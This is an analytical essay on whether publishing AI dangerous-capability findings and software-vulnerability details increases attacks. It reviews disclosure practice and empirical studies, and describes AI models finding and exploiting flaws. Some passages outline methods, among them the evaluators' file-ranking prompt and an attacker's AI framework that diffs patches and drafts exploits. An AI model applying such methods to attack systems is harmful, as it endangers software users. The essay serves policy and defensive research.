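# Does publishing technical details of dangerous AI capabilities increase misuse?

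## What is published, and how it could reach an attacker

Companies that develop large AI models, and the outside organisations that test them, publish reports on what those models can do in hacking, biology, chemistry and cryptography, where such skills could cause serious harm. Governments, researchers and customers use the reports to judge the risk and prepare for it. The reports may also help someone who wants to cause that harm. An evaluator who finds that a model can do something dangerous therefore has to choose which details to publish. People who find flaws in software have faced a version of this choice for decades, and much of the vocabulary and most of the evidence come from them.

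In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic had a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that had found thousands of flaws in widely used software and could often write working attacks on them. More than 99% of the flaws had not yet been fixed. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published the overall results, the method, and a full account of a few flaws that the software's makers had already repaired in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. They described many of the other flaws only in general terms, and conceded that this made some of their claims hard to verify.

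### The vocabulary of software flaws

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or in a cryptographic system that lets someone do what its owner did not authorise. For example, a photo viewer might read the length of a caption from a picture file without checking it, so that a picture with a false length crashes the program. The missing check is a vulnerability because it lets someone shut down a program on another person's computer. The picture with the false length is an exploit, meaning code or a procedure that makes use of a vulnerability. Anyone who publishes such a picture to show that the flaw is real has published a proof of concept. That term covers everything from a simple crash to a complete attack tool, so two studies that both count "proofs of concept" may be counting very different things.

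The viewer's maker repairs the flaw with a patch, an update that corrects the code. A patch protects nobody until the people who run the software install it, a point repeated throughout *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017). The guide was published by CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. A CVE is an entry in the common public register of vulnerabilities, and its number identifies the flaw. For example, CVE-2026-4747 is a flaw that Mythos Preview found in the operating system FreeBSD, where it had gone unnoticed for 17 years.

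A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers use before a patch is available. AI companies use the word more loosely, for any flaw the software's developers did not know about, even if no one has exploited it. Most of the "zero-days" in their reports are of this looser kind, so "previously unknown flaw" is a more accurate name for them.

Under full disclosure, someone who finds a vulnerability publishes the details to everyone at once, whether or not a fix exists. Supporters argue that this shows users the full extent of the problem, lets them press the vendor for a fix, and allows other researchers to reproduce the finding, according to CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices*. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor first and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) describes coordination as the de facto practice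 today.

The delay is set by policy, and it is shrinking. Anthropic's earlier deadline was 90 days, but for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, it aims to publish after 30 days if they are serious and 45 if they are not, or when a patch appears, if sooner. Full technical details generally wait another 30 days after the patch to give users time to install it, according to Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. Longer secrecy is not automatically safer, because attackers may find the flaw on their own and a secret that many parties share is more likely to leak. Both reasons come from CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide that the US cybersecurity agency wrote with American, Japanese, Dutch and British partners.

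### Four levels of detail

Publishers can usually release some details and withhold others. A publication can reveal that a capability exists, how strong it is, how the testers obtained it, or material that a reader can use directly. Suppose a tester has had an AI model examine the photo viewer, and the model has found the caption flaw.

| Level of detail | What the tester prints | What a reader must still do to crash someone's viewer |
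|---|---|---|
| 1. That the capability exists | The model can find flaws that let a picture crash a photo viewer. | Find a flaw, by hand or with a capable model, then build the picture |
| 2. How strong it is | The model succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts, in about an hour each, without human help. | The same work, with better grounds for expecting it to pay off |
| 3. How the testers obtained it | The instructions and tools they gave the model, and the cause of the flaw: the viewer never checks the caption length. | Build the picture |
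| 4. Directly usable material | The picture file itself. | Send it |

The third level contains two kinds of information. The cause of the flaw concerns one program, and loses most of its value to an attacker once users have installed the patch. The instructions and tools are what evaluators call elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and training that draw out the most a model can do in a test. These may still work on other programs after the photo viewer is patched.

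Real reports fall at different levels. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a notice of 7 August about its then unreleased model Astra, stayed almost entirely at the first level. It said that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" capability, one form of which is finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, but it gave no scores. By 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) had reported a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test in which a model writes exploits for known vulnerabilities. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI also built a test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI reported that they existed but withheld the details while it informed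 the maintainers.

Carlini and colleagues published more detail. They printed the gist of their prompt, essentially a request to find a security vulnerability in the program, and explained how they had the model rank a project's files from 1 to 5 by how likely each was to contain a bug. They also walked readers through exploits for two Linux flaws, reasoning that this would add no risk because patches for both had been available for over a year. That reasoning doesn't cover the method, which they also published and which can be used on unpatched software.

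For flaws still without a fix, they printed only a hash, a short string computed from a document. Nobody can recover the document from the hash, but anyone who later receives the document can recompute the hash and confirm that the text existed at the time and has not changed. Anthropic (2026) now keeps a public ledger of flaws that works this way. Before the maintainer hears of a flaw, its entry holds a hash and a date. Anthropic adds the severity after reporting the flaw, and the project's name and the type of bug when the disclosure window closes. As of 2 November 2026, the company had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight.

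### What a capability report contains

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can help someone do serious harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. Many are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. In others, experts try to get dangerous help from the model, or researchers compare people who have the model with people who do not. Developers usually publish the results in a "system card" or "model card" when they release the model.

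*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) is a checklist for such reports, written after consulting 23 experts. It covers chemical and biological benchmarks, though most of it would also apply to hacking. According to the checklist, a good report states which threat the test is relevant to and which results would be alarming or reassuring. It gives the number of test items, an example item and the scoring method, and identifies the exact model version, the active safeguards and the elicitation methods. It also includes the scores with their uncertainty, a comparison with human performance, and the developer's conclusion about risk.

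The conclusion belongs to the first of the four levels, the scores to the second and elicitation to the third, while a sample item may reach the fourth. Elicitation details are awkward to publish because they make a reassuring result credible but are also among the details most likely to help an attacker. A low score can mean that the model lacks the skill, that the testers prompted it badly, or that its safeguards blocked the answers, and an outsider cannot tell which without knowing how the testers ran the test. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave sensitive details out of the public version and show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then adds its own statement.

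### From the page to an attack, and to a defence

An information hazard is true information that could cause harm if it spreads. Publishing it leads to harm only after several steps. Someone with bad intentions has to come across the publication, understand it, and have the means to use it, such as money, equipment, skill or a capable AI model. That person then has to decide to act. CERT/CC's *Why Coordinate* points out that many vulnerabilities may never be used in an attack. Finally, the attack has to get past any defences.

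An attack succeeds only if every step does, so the losses multiply. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 people want to crash other people's photo viewers. Of these, 100 see the report, 40 understand it, 20 can build the picture, 5 actually build it, and 2 reach an unpatched viewer. A publisher can influence some of these numbers. More detail raises the share who understand the report and lowers the skill they need. Publishing later gives users time to install the patch. Neither has much effect on how many people want to cause harm.

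Defenders depend on a similar series of steps, and *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) compares the attacker's steps with the defender's for research in general. The maker of the photo viewer has to learn of the flaw, understand it, write a patch and distribute it. Users then have to learn that the patch matters. CERT/CC's *Public Awareness* describes how that happens in large organisations. A flaw receives a CVE number, the number enters public databases, scanning programs use those databases to flag vulnerable machines, and administrators update those machines. A vendor who fixes a flaw without mentioning it breaks this sequence, and far fewer users install such "silent" fixes.

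Withholding details has a drawback even when a patch exists. CERT/CC says a disclosure should include at least enough detail to make the recipient act, which for a photo viewer might be one sentence and a version number. It is also a mistake to announce a problem before there is a remedy, because attackers can start work while defenders have nothing to install.

The number of attackers who come out at the end of the first series still overstates what a publication did, because some of them would have managed without it. Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of succeeding at a harmful task, compared with what that person could do without the publication or the model:

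uplift = P(success with it) − P(success without it)

Suppose a hobby programmer would find the caption flaw unaided one time in ten, and with a published explanation would crash the viewer six times in ten. The uplift is 50 percentage points. For a specialist who would have succeeded nine times in ten anyway, the uplift cannot exceed 10 points. Both probabilities are hard to observe, especially the second, because nobody can watch the same person act both with and without the publication. Researchers address this with human uplift studies, which compare groups of people, often assigned at random, with and without access to an AI model. The group without it keeps ordinary tools such as internet search, because an attacker would have those anyway.

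### Describing a capability and giving access to it

Human uplift studies measure what people gain from using a model, not what they gain from reading about one, and the two can differ greatly. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits from a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, where Anthropic's previous model had produced two in several hundred attempts. Someone who reads those numbers learns that a model can write such exploits but does not get a working exploit. By contrast, Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked the model for a way into a system before going home and had a complete, working exploit the next morning.

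Developers now decide separately what to publish about a model and who can use it. Anthropic published a 244-page model card for Mythos Preview, its first for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. The company gave access to a group of large technology and finance companies and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Since October 2026, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's strongest models, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026). OpenAI released Astra widely in September but initially limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The scores OpenAI had published for Astra came from this restricted version, so ordinary customers could read about abilities that their own version would not provide.

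A published prompt or testing method is of little use to someone without a model strong enough to apply it. Anthropic expects models of similar ability to become broadly available. If they do, a description of a method that was harmless when published will become more useful to attackers, and by then nobody can withdraw it.

### Why most of the data comes from software

To measure whether publication leads to misuse, a researcher needs to know when the information came out and when the attacks took place. Software security has data on both. CVE entries, patches, advisories and the exploit code posted in public archives are all dated, and security products on many computers log attempted attacks, often in enough detail to match them to a particular flaw. Biology and chemistry have no comparable data, because deliberate attacks are few and no instrument records failed attempts.

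In *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*, Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020) used dated records to measure how often and how quickly exploit code becomes public. They matched 75,807 vulnerabilities from a six-year period against two archives of exploit code and found public exploits for 3,164. About 4.1% of vulnerabilities had one within a year. Where an exploit did appear, the median delay was two days and the mean was 91, so most appeared almost immediately and a minority much later. These dates show only when the code became public, and an attack using it would still take several more steps.

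The records also leave out flaws that nobody disclosed. CERT/CC observes that data on the results of secrecy are scarce because flaws that their finders don't disclose are by definition hidden. Researchers can count the attacks that followed a publication, but they can't compare that number with the attacks on undisclosed flaws.

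## Attacks before and after a flaw is disclosed

Most of the figures quoted about publishing software flaws come from four studies of attacks between 2002 and 2020. Two track flaws before and after disclosure, one compares full disclosure with coordinated disclosure, and one compares flaws with and without public exploit code. In all four, attacks were more numerous, earlier or more widespread where attackers had more public information. It is much less clear how many of those attacks publication caused.

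### The same flaws before and after

In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) used old download records to count some of the attacks that exploited flaws before they were disclosed. The records came from Symantec, an antivirus company that had kept a log since February 2008 of the programs its customers downloaded. The log covered 11 million computers and held hashes of about 300 million different files, both harmless and malicious. If a file later turned out to be part of an attack, the log showed when it had first appeared, even if no antivirus product had recognised it then.

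Bilge and Dumitras began with publicly known flaws in Windows and Windows programs. For each flaw, they looked up the matching antivirus signatures, the patterns that Symantec's products use to recognise malicious files. They took the hashes of files those signatures had caught from records of past detections, then searched for them in the download log. If any of those files had been downloaded before the flaw was disclosed, they counted the flaw as a zero-day, whether or not a patch existed.

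The search found 18 such flaws, including 11 that nobody had previously known to be zero-days. Attackers had been using them for 312 days on average before disclosure. For 14 of the 18 flaws, the attacks had reached fewer than 35 of the 11 million computers. Attacks using a Windows flaw best known from the Stuxnet worm had reached the most computers, 1.5 million.

After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000, depending on the flaw. The number of different malicious files exploiting each flaw also rose, by a factor of 183 to 85,000. Attackers often repackage a file so that antivirus products won't recognise it, but Bilge and Dumitras doubted that this alone could explain so large an increase. They thought it more likely that other malware writers had copied exploits known to work.

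The increase ranges from a doubling to five orders of magnitude, but people usually quote only the top figure. The starting numbers also matter. If attackers used a flaw against three computers before it was disclosed, 300 attacks afterwards would be a hundredfold increase.

Because Bilge and Dumitras compared attacks on each flaw before and after disclosure, differences in how attractive the flaws were to attackers cannot explain the rise. However, the timing of disclosure is not random. Security staff sometimes discover a flaw by noticing an attack, and they are more likely to notice a campaign that is already growing, so some of the later rise might have happened anyway. Attackers who expect disclosure may also hurry to use a flaw before it becomes public. In 2011, attackers sent the exploit used against the security company RSA to 15 organisations in the two weeks before the flaw was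 disclosed. A late rush like this raises the number of attacks counted before disclosure and makes the jump look smaller.

When a flaw is disclosed, people learn that it exists, the vendor often releases a patch at about the same time, and someone may post exploit code. Only four of the 18 flaws had a recorded release date for public exploit code, and in all four cases the code came out within a day of disclosure. These data cannot show whether attackers were responding to the announcement, the patch or the code.

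### When detection improves at the same moment

A larger doubt is that Bilge and Dumitras counted attacks differently before and after disclosure. They used downloads of files that later proved malicious for the period before, and antivirus detections for the period after. Antivirus companies write signatures for a flaw once it is public, so they get better at detecting attacks just when researchers are looking for a change.

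Recorded attacks on a flaw can increase after disclosure even if the number of actual attacks stays the same. Suppose attackers make 100 attacks a day both before and after disclosure. Before disclosure, security products recognise 1% of them and record one a day. Afterwards, a new signature lets the products recognise 80% and record 80 a day, an 80-fold increase.

The same arithmetic works for any pair of detection rates:

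recorded increase = real increase × (detection rate after ÷ detection rate before)

With the rates in the example, a recorded 100,000-fold increase would mean a real 1,250-fold increase, and a recorded doubling would mean that attacks had fallen by 97.5%. Better detection could account for all of a 100,000-fold increase only if the earlier records had missed all but about one attack in 100,000. Detection could therefore plausibly explain the small increases in the study, but it is a poor explanation for the largest.

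Searching old downloads finds attacks that no product recognised at the time, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The download log held only programs, while the antivirus records also included malicious documents. An attacker who altered the file for each victim left hashes that might never appear again. Partly for these reasons, the method missed 24 zero-days that Symantec's own analysts had reported. The antivirus records also counted detections rather than downloads, with 225 million detections on 9 million computers, or 25 for each. These limitations tend to make the "before" count too low relative to the "after" count. The study is good evidence that some flaws attract far more attacks once they are public, but its multiples don't reliably measure the increase.

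### One instrument and a comparison group

A fairer test would count attacks the same way throughout and also examine flaws that stayed secret. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, did both on a small scale. They used honeypots, computers connected to the internet as bait. Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact a honeypot, so almost all the traffic it receives is hostile. Fourteen honeypots stored all their traffic for nine weeks between November 2002 and December 2003.

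The researchers then searched this traffic for the patterns of attacks on 328 flaws they had picked at random from a public database. Because they applied the same patterns to all the stored traffic, detection did not suddenly improve when a flaw became public. A pattern based on a published exploit could still miss an earlier, private exploit that worked differently.

At any given time, each flaw was secret, published without a patch, or patched. Flaws that were not yet public when the honeypots recorded the traffic counted as secret and served as the comparison group. For example, if attacks on a newly published flaw rose by five a day while attacks on secret flaws rose by two, the estimated effect of publication would be three additional attacks a day.

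In this comparison, publishing a flaw added 0.74 attacks a day, releasing a patch for a flaw that was already public removed 0.48, and publishing a flaw and its patch together added about 0.25. In a regression that allowed for lasting differences between flaws, publication added only 0.11 attacks per computer a day, and patches appeared to add 0.17 instead of reducing attacks. When Arora and colleagues accounted for the time since publication and since the patch, patching a public flaw reduced attacks again, while patching an undisclosed one caused a spike that gradually faded.

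The results that changed sign with the method deserve little weight, and the data behind them were thin. Only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks during the study, and honeypots miss attackers who choose a particular victim. But publication raised the number of attacks in every version of the analysis. This is better evidence of an effect than the far larger multiples from the antivirus records, because neither the choice of flaws nor a change in detection easily explains it.

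Attacks increased after a patch, probably because the patch shows attackers what was wrong. The first attack came an average of 16 days after a flaw was disclosed with a patch, compared with 40 days when it was disclosed without one.

Arora and colleagues also set out a simple model of why publication and patching pull in opposite directions. An attacker pays a fixed cost to write or obtain an exploit, and then a small cost for each attempt. The attempts bring in money only when they reach a machine that has the flaw and lacks the patch. An attack is therefore worthwhile when

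cost of the exploit < number of attempts × (value of a success × share of machines still vulnerable − cost of an attempt)

Suppose an attacker can make 1,000 attempts at 10 cents each, a success is worth $5, and one machine in five is vulnerable. The attempts bring in $1,000 on average and cost $100, so the attacker can spend up to $900 on the exploit without losing money. Someone who would need $5,000 worth of work to write the exploit won't attack until a working version is free. If 90% of the vulnerable machines are then patched, the attempts bring in $100 on average and still cost $100, so even a free exploit yields no profit. Publishing code lowers the cost of obtaining an exploit at once, while patching lowers the return from using it only as fast as people install the patch.

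### Earlier attacks, but the same total

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compares attacks after full disclosure with attacks after coordinated disclosure, which the paper calls "limited" disclosure. The data are alerts from intrusion detection systems, which watch a company's network for traffic that resembles known attacks. Mitra and Ransbotham's article in the LSE Business Review gives the total as 2.4 billion alerts from 960 firms, and Bhattacharya's seminar notes on the paper date the alerts to 2006 and 2007.

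Full disclosure made a difference on three of the four outcomes they measured:

| Outcome | Full disclosure compared with coordinated disclosure |
|---|---|
| Speed at which attacks spread from firm to firm | Faster |
| Share of firms that attackers reached | Higher |
| Risk of a first attack, on any given day, for a firm that had so far escaped | Higher |
| Total number of attacks | About the same |

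Attacks on fully disclosed flaws started and ended sooner. The effect of full disclosure was greater when people were reporting many flaws at once. Mitra and Ransbotham suggest that attackers may concentrate on periods when defenders are overstretched.

Attackers could reach more firms without making more attacks. Suppose that 100 firms each receive ten attacks over a year after coordinated disclosure, while 125 firms each receive eight attacks over six months after full disclosure. The total is 1,000 attacks in both cases, but 25 more firms are attacked after full disclosure.

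Later papers tend to repeat only the result on total volume. For example, *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) cites the study for the point that even untimely disclosures do not seem to increase attack volumes. The citation is accurate, but it omits the findings that attacks came earlier and reached more firms. An earlier version of the research, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2013), covered the same number of firms and reported slightly fewer attacks in total after full disclosure. Neither version supports the view that full disclosure increases the total. But both compare two ways of making a flaw public, so neither can show how many attacks the flaw would have attracted if it had stayed secret.

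The same number of attacks can do more damage if they come earlier. The alerts record attempted attacks, which are more likely to succeed before people have installed the patch. If 1,000 attacks arrive when 80% of the targets are vulnerable, up to 800 can succeed, compared with up to 300 when 30% are vulnerable. But full disclosure may also get people to act sooner. Mitra and Ransbotham think the attacks ended early because countermeasures arrived faster, so the attacks stopped working and the attackers moved on. They therefore decline to conclude that coordinated disclosure is better.

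Changes in detection are a problem here too. An intrusion detection system raises an alert only if it has a suitable signature, so the recorded start of the attacks depends partly on when the signature arrived. Public details might let security companies write a signature sooner, but coordination might let them prepare one before disclosure. The bias could make full disclosure look worse or better than it was.

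### Attackers who switch between flaws

A count of attacks on one flaw does not show what the attackers were doing before they exploited it. Allodi and colleagues argue that people who attack large numbers of computers avoid unnecessary work. Developing a new exploit takes much more work than continuing to use an old one, so the researchers expect attackers to keep using the old one until so many people have installed the patch that it is no longer worthwhile.

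The researchers tested this model on two million attack signatures that Symantec recorded. As the model predicts, mass attackers mostly used one flaw per version of a program, preferred flaws that were easy to exploit, and were slow to adopt new ones. Earlier research they cite found real attacks on only about 100 of 50,000 known flaws.

Attacks on a flaw may rise after an exploit is published without any rise in total attacks, because attackers can switch from other flaws. Suppose a group makes 1,000 attacks a day with an exploit for flaw A. Someone publishes an exploit for flaw B, and the group switches 600 of its daily attacks to B. A researcher who studies only flaw B sees attacks rise from zero to 600, while the total remains 1,000. Comparing B with other flaws can increase the error. If flaw A is the comparison, its attacks fall by 600, and subtracting this change from the rise in B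 gives an apparent effect of 1,200.

Publication can still do harm when attackers only switch flaws. The group presumably moved to B because it worked better, so more of the 1,000 attacks may now succeed. Anyone who could not attack at all before the code came out also adds to the total, because they had no earlier attacks to switch from. Separating new attacks from relocated ones would require adding up attacks across all flaws, which none of the four historical studies does.

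### Public code and fifteen times the exploitation

The figures cited most often in arguments about exploit code come from *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*, a 2021 report by the Cyentia Institute and the company Kenna Security. The report covers CVEs published from 2017 to 2020. It combines Kenna's records of more than 6 billion instances of vulnerabilities, on 13 million machines and other assets at nearly 500 organisations, with exploitation data from the security company Fortinet and others.

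Among flaws that attackers exploited, those with public exploit code had nearly 15 times as much exploitation activity as those without, and the activity affected six times as many organisations. For flaws that let an attacker run programs on someone else's computer over a network (remote code execution), the Cyentia Institute reports a nearly 30-fold difference. When exploit code came out before the patch, exploitation began an average of 98 days earlier.

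These multiples sit alongside a fact that seems to point the other way. Public code existed for 6.5% of the flaws, and attackers exploited 3.7%, but only 1.3% fell into both groups. For every 1,000 flaws, that gives the following numbers:

| | Exploited | No exploitation seen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public exploit code | 13 | 52 | 65 |
| No public exploit code | 24 | 911 | 935 |
| Total | 37 | 963 | 1,000 |

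Of the 37 exploited flaws, 24 had no known public exploit code. Attackers write their own, buy it, or use techniques that need none. Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start* gives the example of SQL injection, in which an attacker can type database commands into a badly protected web form. Conversely, four in five flaws with public code showed no sign of exploitation.

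Even so, flaws with public code may account for most of the activity. If each of the 13 flaws with code had 15 times as much activity as each of the 24 without, the 13 would account for 89% of the total. So attacks can happen without public code, and public code is often not enough for an attack, but it is associated with large-scale attacks.

### Why researchers write code for some flaws and not others

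The 15-fold difference compares different flaws, and the ones with public code were not chosen at random. People who write exploits prefer more severe flaws. Using the standard severity ratings, *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (2025) found public proofs of concept for 4% of low-severity flaws, 9% of medium, 11% of high and 14% of critical ones.

Attackers also prefer some flaws to others. If researchers tend to write code for the same flaws, those with public code could attract far more attacks even if the code had no effect. Suppose each flaw in a popular program attracts 150 attacks and each flaw in an obscure one attracts 10, with or without public code. If researchers write code only for the popular program, each flaw with code will attract 15 times as many attacks as each flaw without it. The attacks will also hit more organisations, because more organisations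 use the popular program.

Nobody knows how much of the real figure comes from selection. Severity is an imperfect guide, since Allodi and colleagues cite research in which severity scores matched actual attacks poorly. The figure for remote code execution compares flaws of one dangerous type with each other, and the difference is larger than across all flaws. This is some evidence that the type of flaw does not explain the whole difference. But flaws of the same type can still differ in how easy they are to exploit and how many people use the affected software.

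Attacks can also lead people to publish exploit code. A defender who captures an exploit during an attack may publish it as a warning, and the flaw then counts as one with public code. This matters particularly for the 98 days, because early exploitation could cause early publication. If attackers are already using an unpatched flaw, people have more reason to publish code before the patch, and they have a working example to copy.

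Detection may also add to the difference. Security companies can use public exploit code to write and test signatures, which makes attacks on the same flaws easier to recognise. Attacks that use private code are more likely to go unrecorded.

The researchers drew a causal conclusion. Jay Jacobs of Cyentia told Help Net Security that "publicly sharing exploit code benefits attackers more than defenders". The article says they eliminated several competing hypotheses, but the ones it describes are about whether early code helps defenders patch faster or detect attacks. The researchers found little sign of either. That weakens the case for releasing code early, but it does not rule out that attackers and exploit writers were drawn to the same flaws. The article also describes the 98 days as a period in which attackers exploit more machines than defenders can fix. Cyentia's own page describes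 them as an earlier start to exploitation, which is the safer reading.

### Which study escapes which problem

| Study | Choice of flaws | Changing detection | Switching between flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilge and Dumitras | Mostly escapes, by comparing each flaw with itself | Partly escapes, by searching old downloads | Does not escape |
| Arora and colleagues | Mostly escapes, by tracking the same flaws and subtracting the trend among secret ones | Mostly escapes, by searching all traffic for the same patterns | Does not escape, and may count a switch twice |
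| Mitra and Ransbotham | Partly escapes, by using recorded characteristics of the flaws | Does not escape | Does not escape |
| Cyentia Institute | Does not escape | Does not escape | Does not escape |

The study best protected against the first two problems has the smallest sample, and the largest study is the least protected. Together, the studies suggest that publication leads to more attacks on the published flaw, or at least to earlier ones, but they are too weak to establish that it multiplies attacks by 15, 30 or 100,000. None of them measures the effect on the total number of attacks, which could be much smaller than the effect on attacks against one flaw.

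### Newer evidence and the problem of dates

Newer data are more plentiful, but they do not always record when attacks began. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, examined the exploitation dates that open sources give for 3,756 flaws. For 2,401 of them, the date was the day a catalogue listed the flaw. CISA's catalogue, for instance, listed 287 flaws on its first day, 3 November 2021, although attackers had started using them earlier. Only 875 dates came from first-hand observation, such as an attack on a honeypot.

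One error they corrected was that 40% of the exploitation dates in their first measurement were really the dates on which someone had published an exploit. A researcher using those dates would have found that attacks began the day the code came out, because the data recorded its publication as an attack.

Recording internet traffic avoids this mistake. In *The CVE Wayback Machine*, Pauley, Barford and McDaniel (2023) reconstructed when attackers exploited 63 threats over two years. They used an internet telescope, a set of cloud computers that records unsolicited traffic. Their method is similar to the honeypot method of 2002 and 2003, but with a larger instrument. They concluded that coordinated disclosure across different vendors worked less well than people had thought.

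The most recent attempt to identify cause and effect uses a sudden increase in disclosures. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) compared the large US firms that received Mythos Preview around the launch of Project Glasswing with technology firms in China and Russia that could not obtain the model. Relative to the comparison group, firms with access published more than twice as many flaws as before, or about 36 more per firm each month. If any disclosure helps attackers, this increase should have led to more attacks.

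Mosk found no such increase. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch. The share alone is not very informative, because the number of disclosed flaws had grown so much. More usefully, the number of exploited flaws did not change in a second comparison, with large firms outside China. The fall came mainly from flaws that attackers were already exploiting at disclosure, which suggests that defenders were finding more flaws before attackers did.

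This design avoids one weakness of the older studies, because the additional disclosures came from access to a new model and not from attacks that had drawn attention to the flaws. But Anthropic chose the firms, and Chinese firms follow different disclosure rules. The study also counts exploited flaws, so a flaw that attackers used once counts the same as one they used a million times. The expected effect is also small. At the earlier rate of 1.4%, 36 additional flaws would lead to about one additional exploited flaw per firm every two months.

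The result also concerns disclosures with limited technical detail. A CVE entry gives the affected product, the severity and the type of weakness, so an attacker still has most of the work to do. Mosk's finding therefore does not rule out that working exploit code increases attacks. It is evidence against the broader claim that every additional disclosure leads to more exploitation, at least when large vendors find the flaws themselves and can prepare the fixes.

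## How quickly patches, code and hints become attacks

The work an attacker must do after a bare disclosure depends on what else is public. By the time a CVE entry appears, the vendor has often released a patch, which contains far more information than the entry. An attacker who can extract that information may not need anyone else's exploit code.

### What a patch gives away

A patch changes the faulty part of a program, so anyone who has the old and new versions can compare them and see where the fault was. For example, if a photo viewer used a caption's length without checking it, the patch might add a check that the length fits the file. Anyone who sees that check can infer that the old version mishandles false lengths, even if the maker announced only "security improvements".

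To turn that knowledge into an exploit, the attacker still has to pick the security fix out of the other changes in the update, work out what input the new version rejects, and produce an input that makes the old version fail. For anything beyond a crash, the attacker must also make the failure do something useful. The old version remains available, so an attacker can keep testing in private until something works.

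The difficulty of turning a patch into an attack varies a great deal. Some updates mix one security repair with hundreds of unrelated changes. Many vendors distribute only machine instructions, which are much harder to read than the code programmers write. Open-source projects publish that code, so attackers can sometimes read a repair before users can install it. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy describe a flaw whose listed patch was a source code change not yet included in any released version. In another case, the repaired version came out 20 days before anyone disclosed the flaw. Attackers who compared the versions had those 20 days to develop an attack while users had no particular reason to hurry to update.

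A patch can also help attackers find flaws it does not fix. According to Google's *The ups and downs of 0-days*, 17 of the 41 zero-days detected in 2022 were variants of previously reported flaws. An attacker who understands one mistake can look for the same mistake elsewhere in the program, or for a way around an incomplete fix. Google also found attackers using patched flaws as if they were zero-days, which works if the victim's device has not yet received the patch.

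### From comparison by hand to an attacker's AI framework

Researchers automated parts of this work long before language models existed. In 2008, David Brumley and colleagues used patches for five Microsoft programs to generate exploits automatically. Language models make the approach more flexible because they can also read release notes and published research, and an AI agent can test its own attempts.

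Such agents are better suited to patched flaws than to unknown ones, because a security patch shows that there is a flaw to find. An agent looking for an unknown flaw may search for days in code that has none. Attackers have used AI on both patched and unknown flaws. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks attackers, reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed someone had developed with AI. A criminal group had planned to use it on a large scale.

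By the autumn, exploitation of patched flaws was growing faster. The figures come from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) gives the monthly averages for all exploited flaws and for zero-days, and the last row is the difference between them.

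| Exploited flaws per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All exploited flaws | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| Flaws first exploited after a patch | about 2.5 | about 7 |

Patched flaws therefore account for roughly 4.5 of the 7.5 additional flaws exploited each month. The rise in zero-days may also come largely from one month. Faisal (2026), in *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits*, reports 22 zero-days in August, which would leave an average of about nine for the other seven months, barely more than in 2025.

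These counts don't show what tools the attackers used. Greig (2026), in *Google*, quotes Google's researchers as saying it was "possible" that attackers found it easier to have AI analyse patches, announcements and published code than to look for new zero-days. Attackers also had more flaws to choose from, because monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. The increase in exploitation does not contradict Mosk's finding that the extra disclosures from firms with Mythos Preview brought no extra exploitation, because Google counted flaws from all vendors and had no comparison group.

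One of the flaws described in Google's report was in software from BeyondTrust. An AI agent built by the company Hacktron AI had discovered it without human help. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its public disclosure, and five more groups followed within seven days.

In early September, Google Threat Intelligence Group had still seen no attacks that AI ran entirely unaided. It reported one on 16 November in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes a program called exploit_agent, which the team found on a server that an attacker had left exposed. The program was connected to several language models and continuously compared the code of popular web applications before and after each patch. When it identified a likely flaw, it drafted an exploit and ran it automatically.

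The same server held data stolen from victims, so its operator was carrying out real attacks. But it also held scripts for guessing passwords and for installing programs that give an intruder remote control of a website. The operator may have stolen the data with those scripts rather than with exploits that the AI wrote. The find shows that an attacker had automated the step from patch to exploit, but not how often the exploits worked. Google notes that such frameworks leave conspicuous traces, which for now makes them easier to detect.

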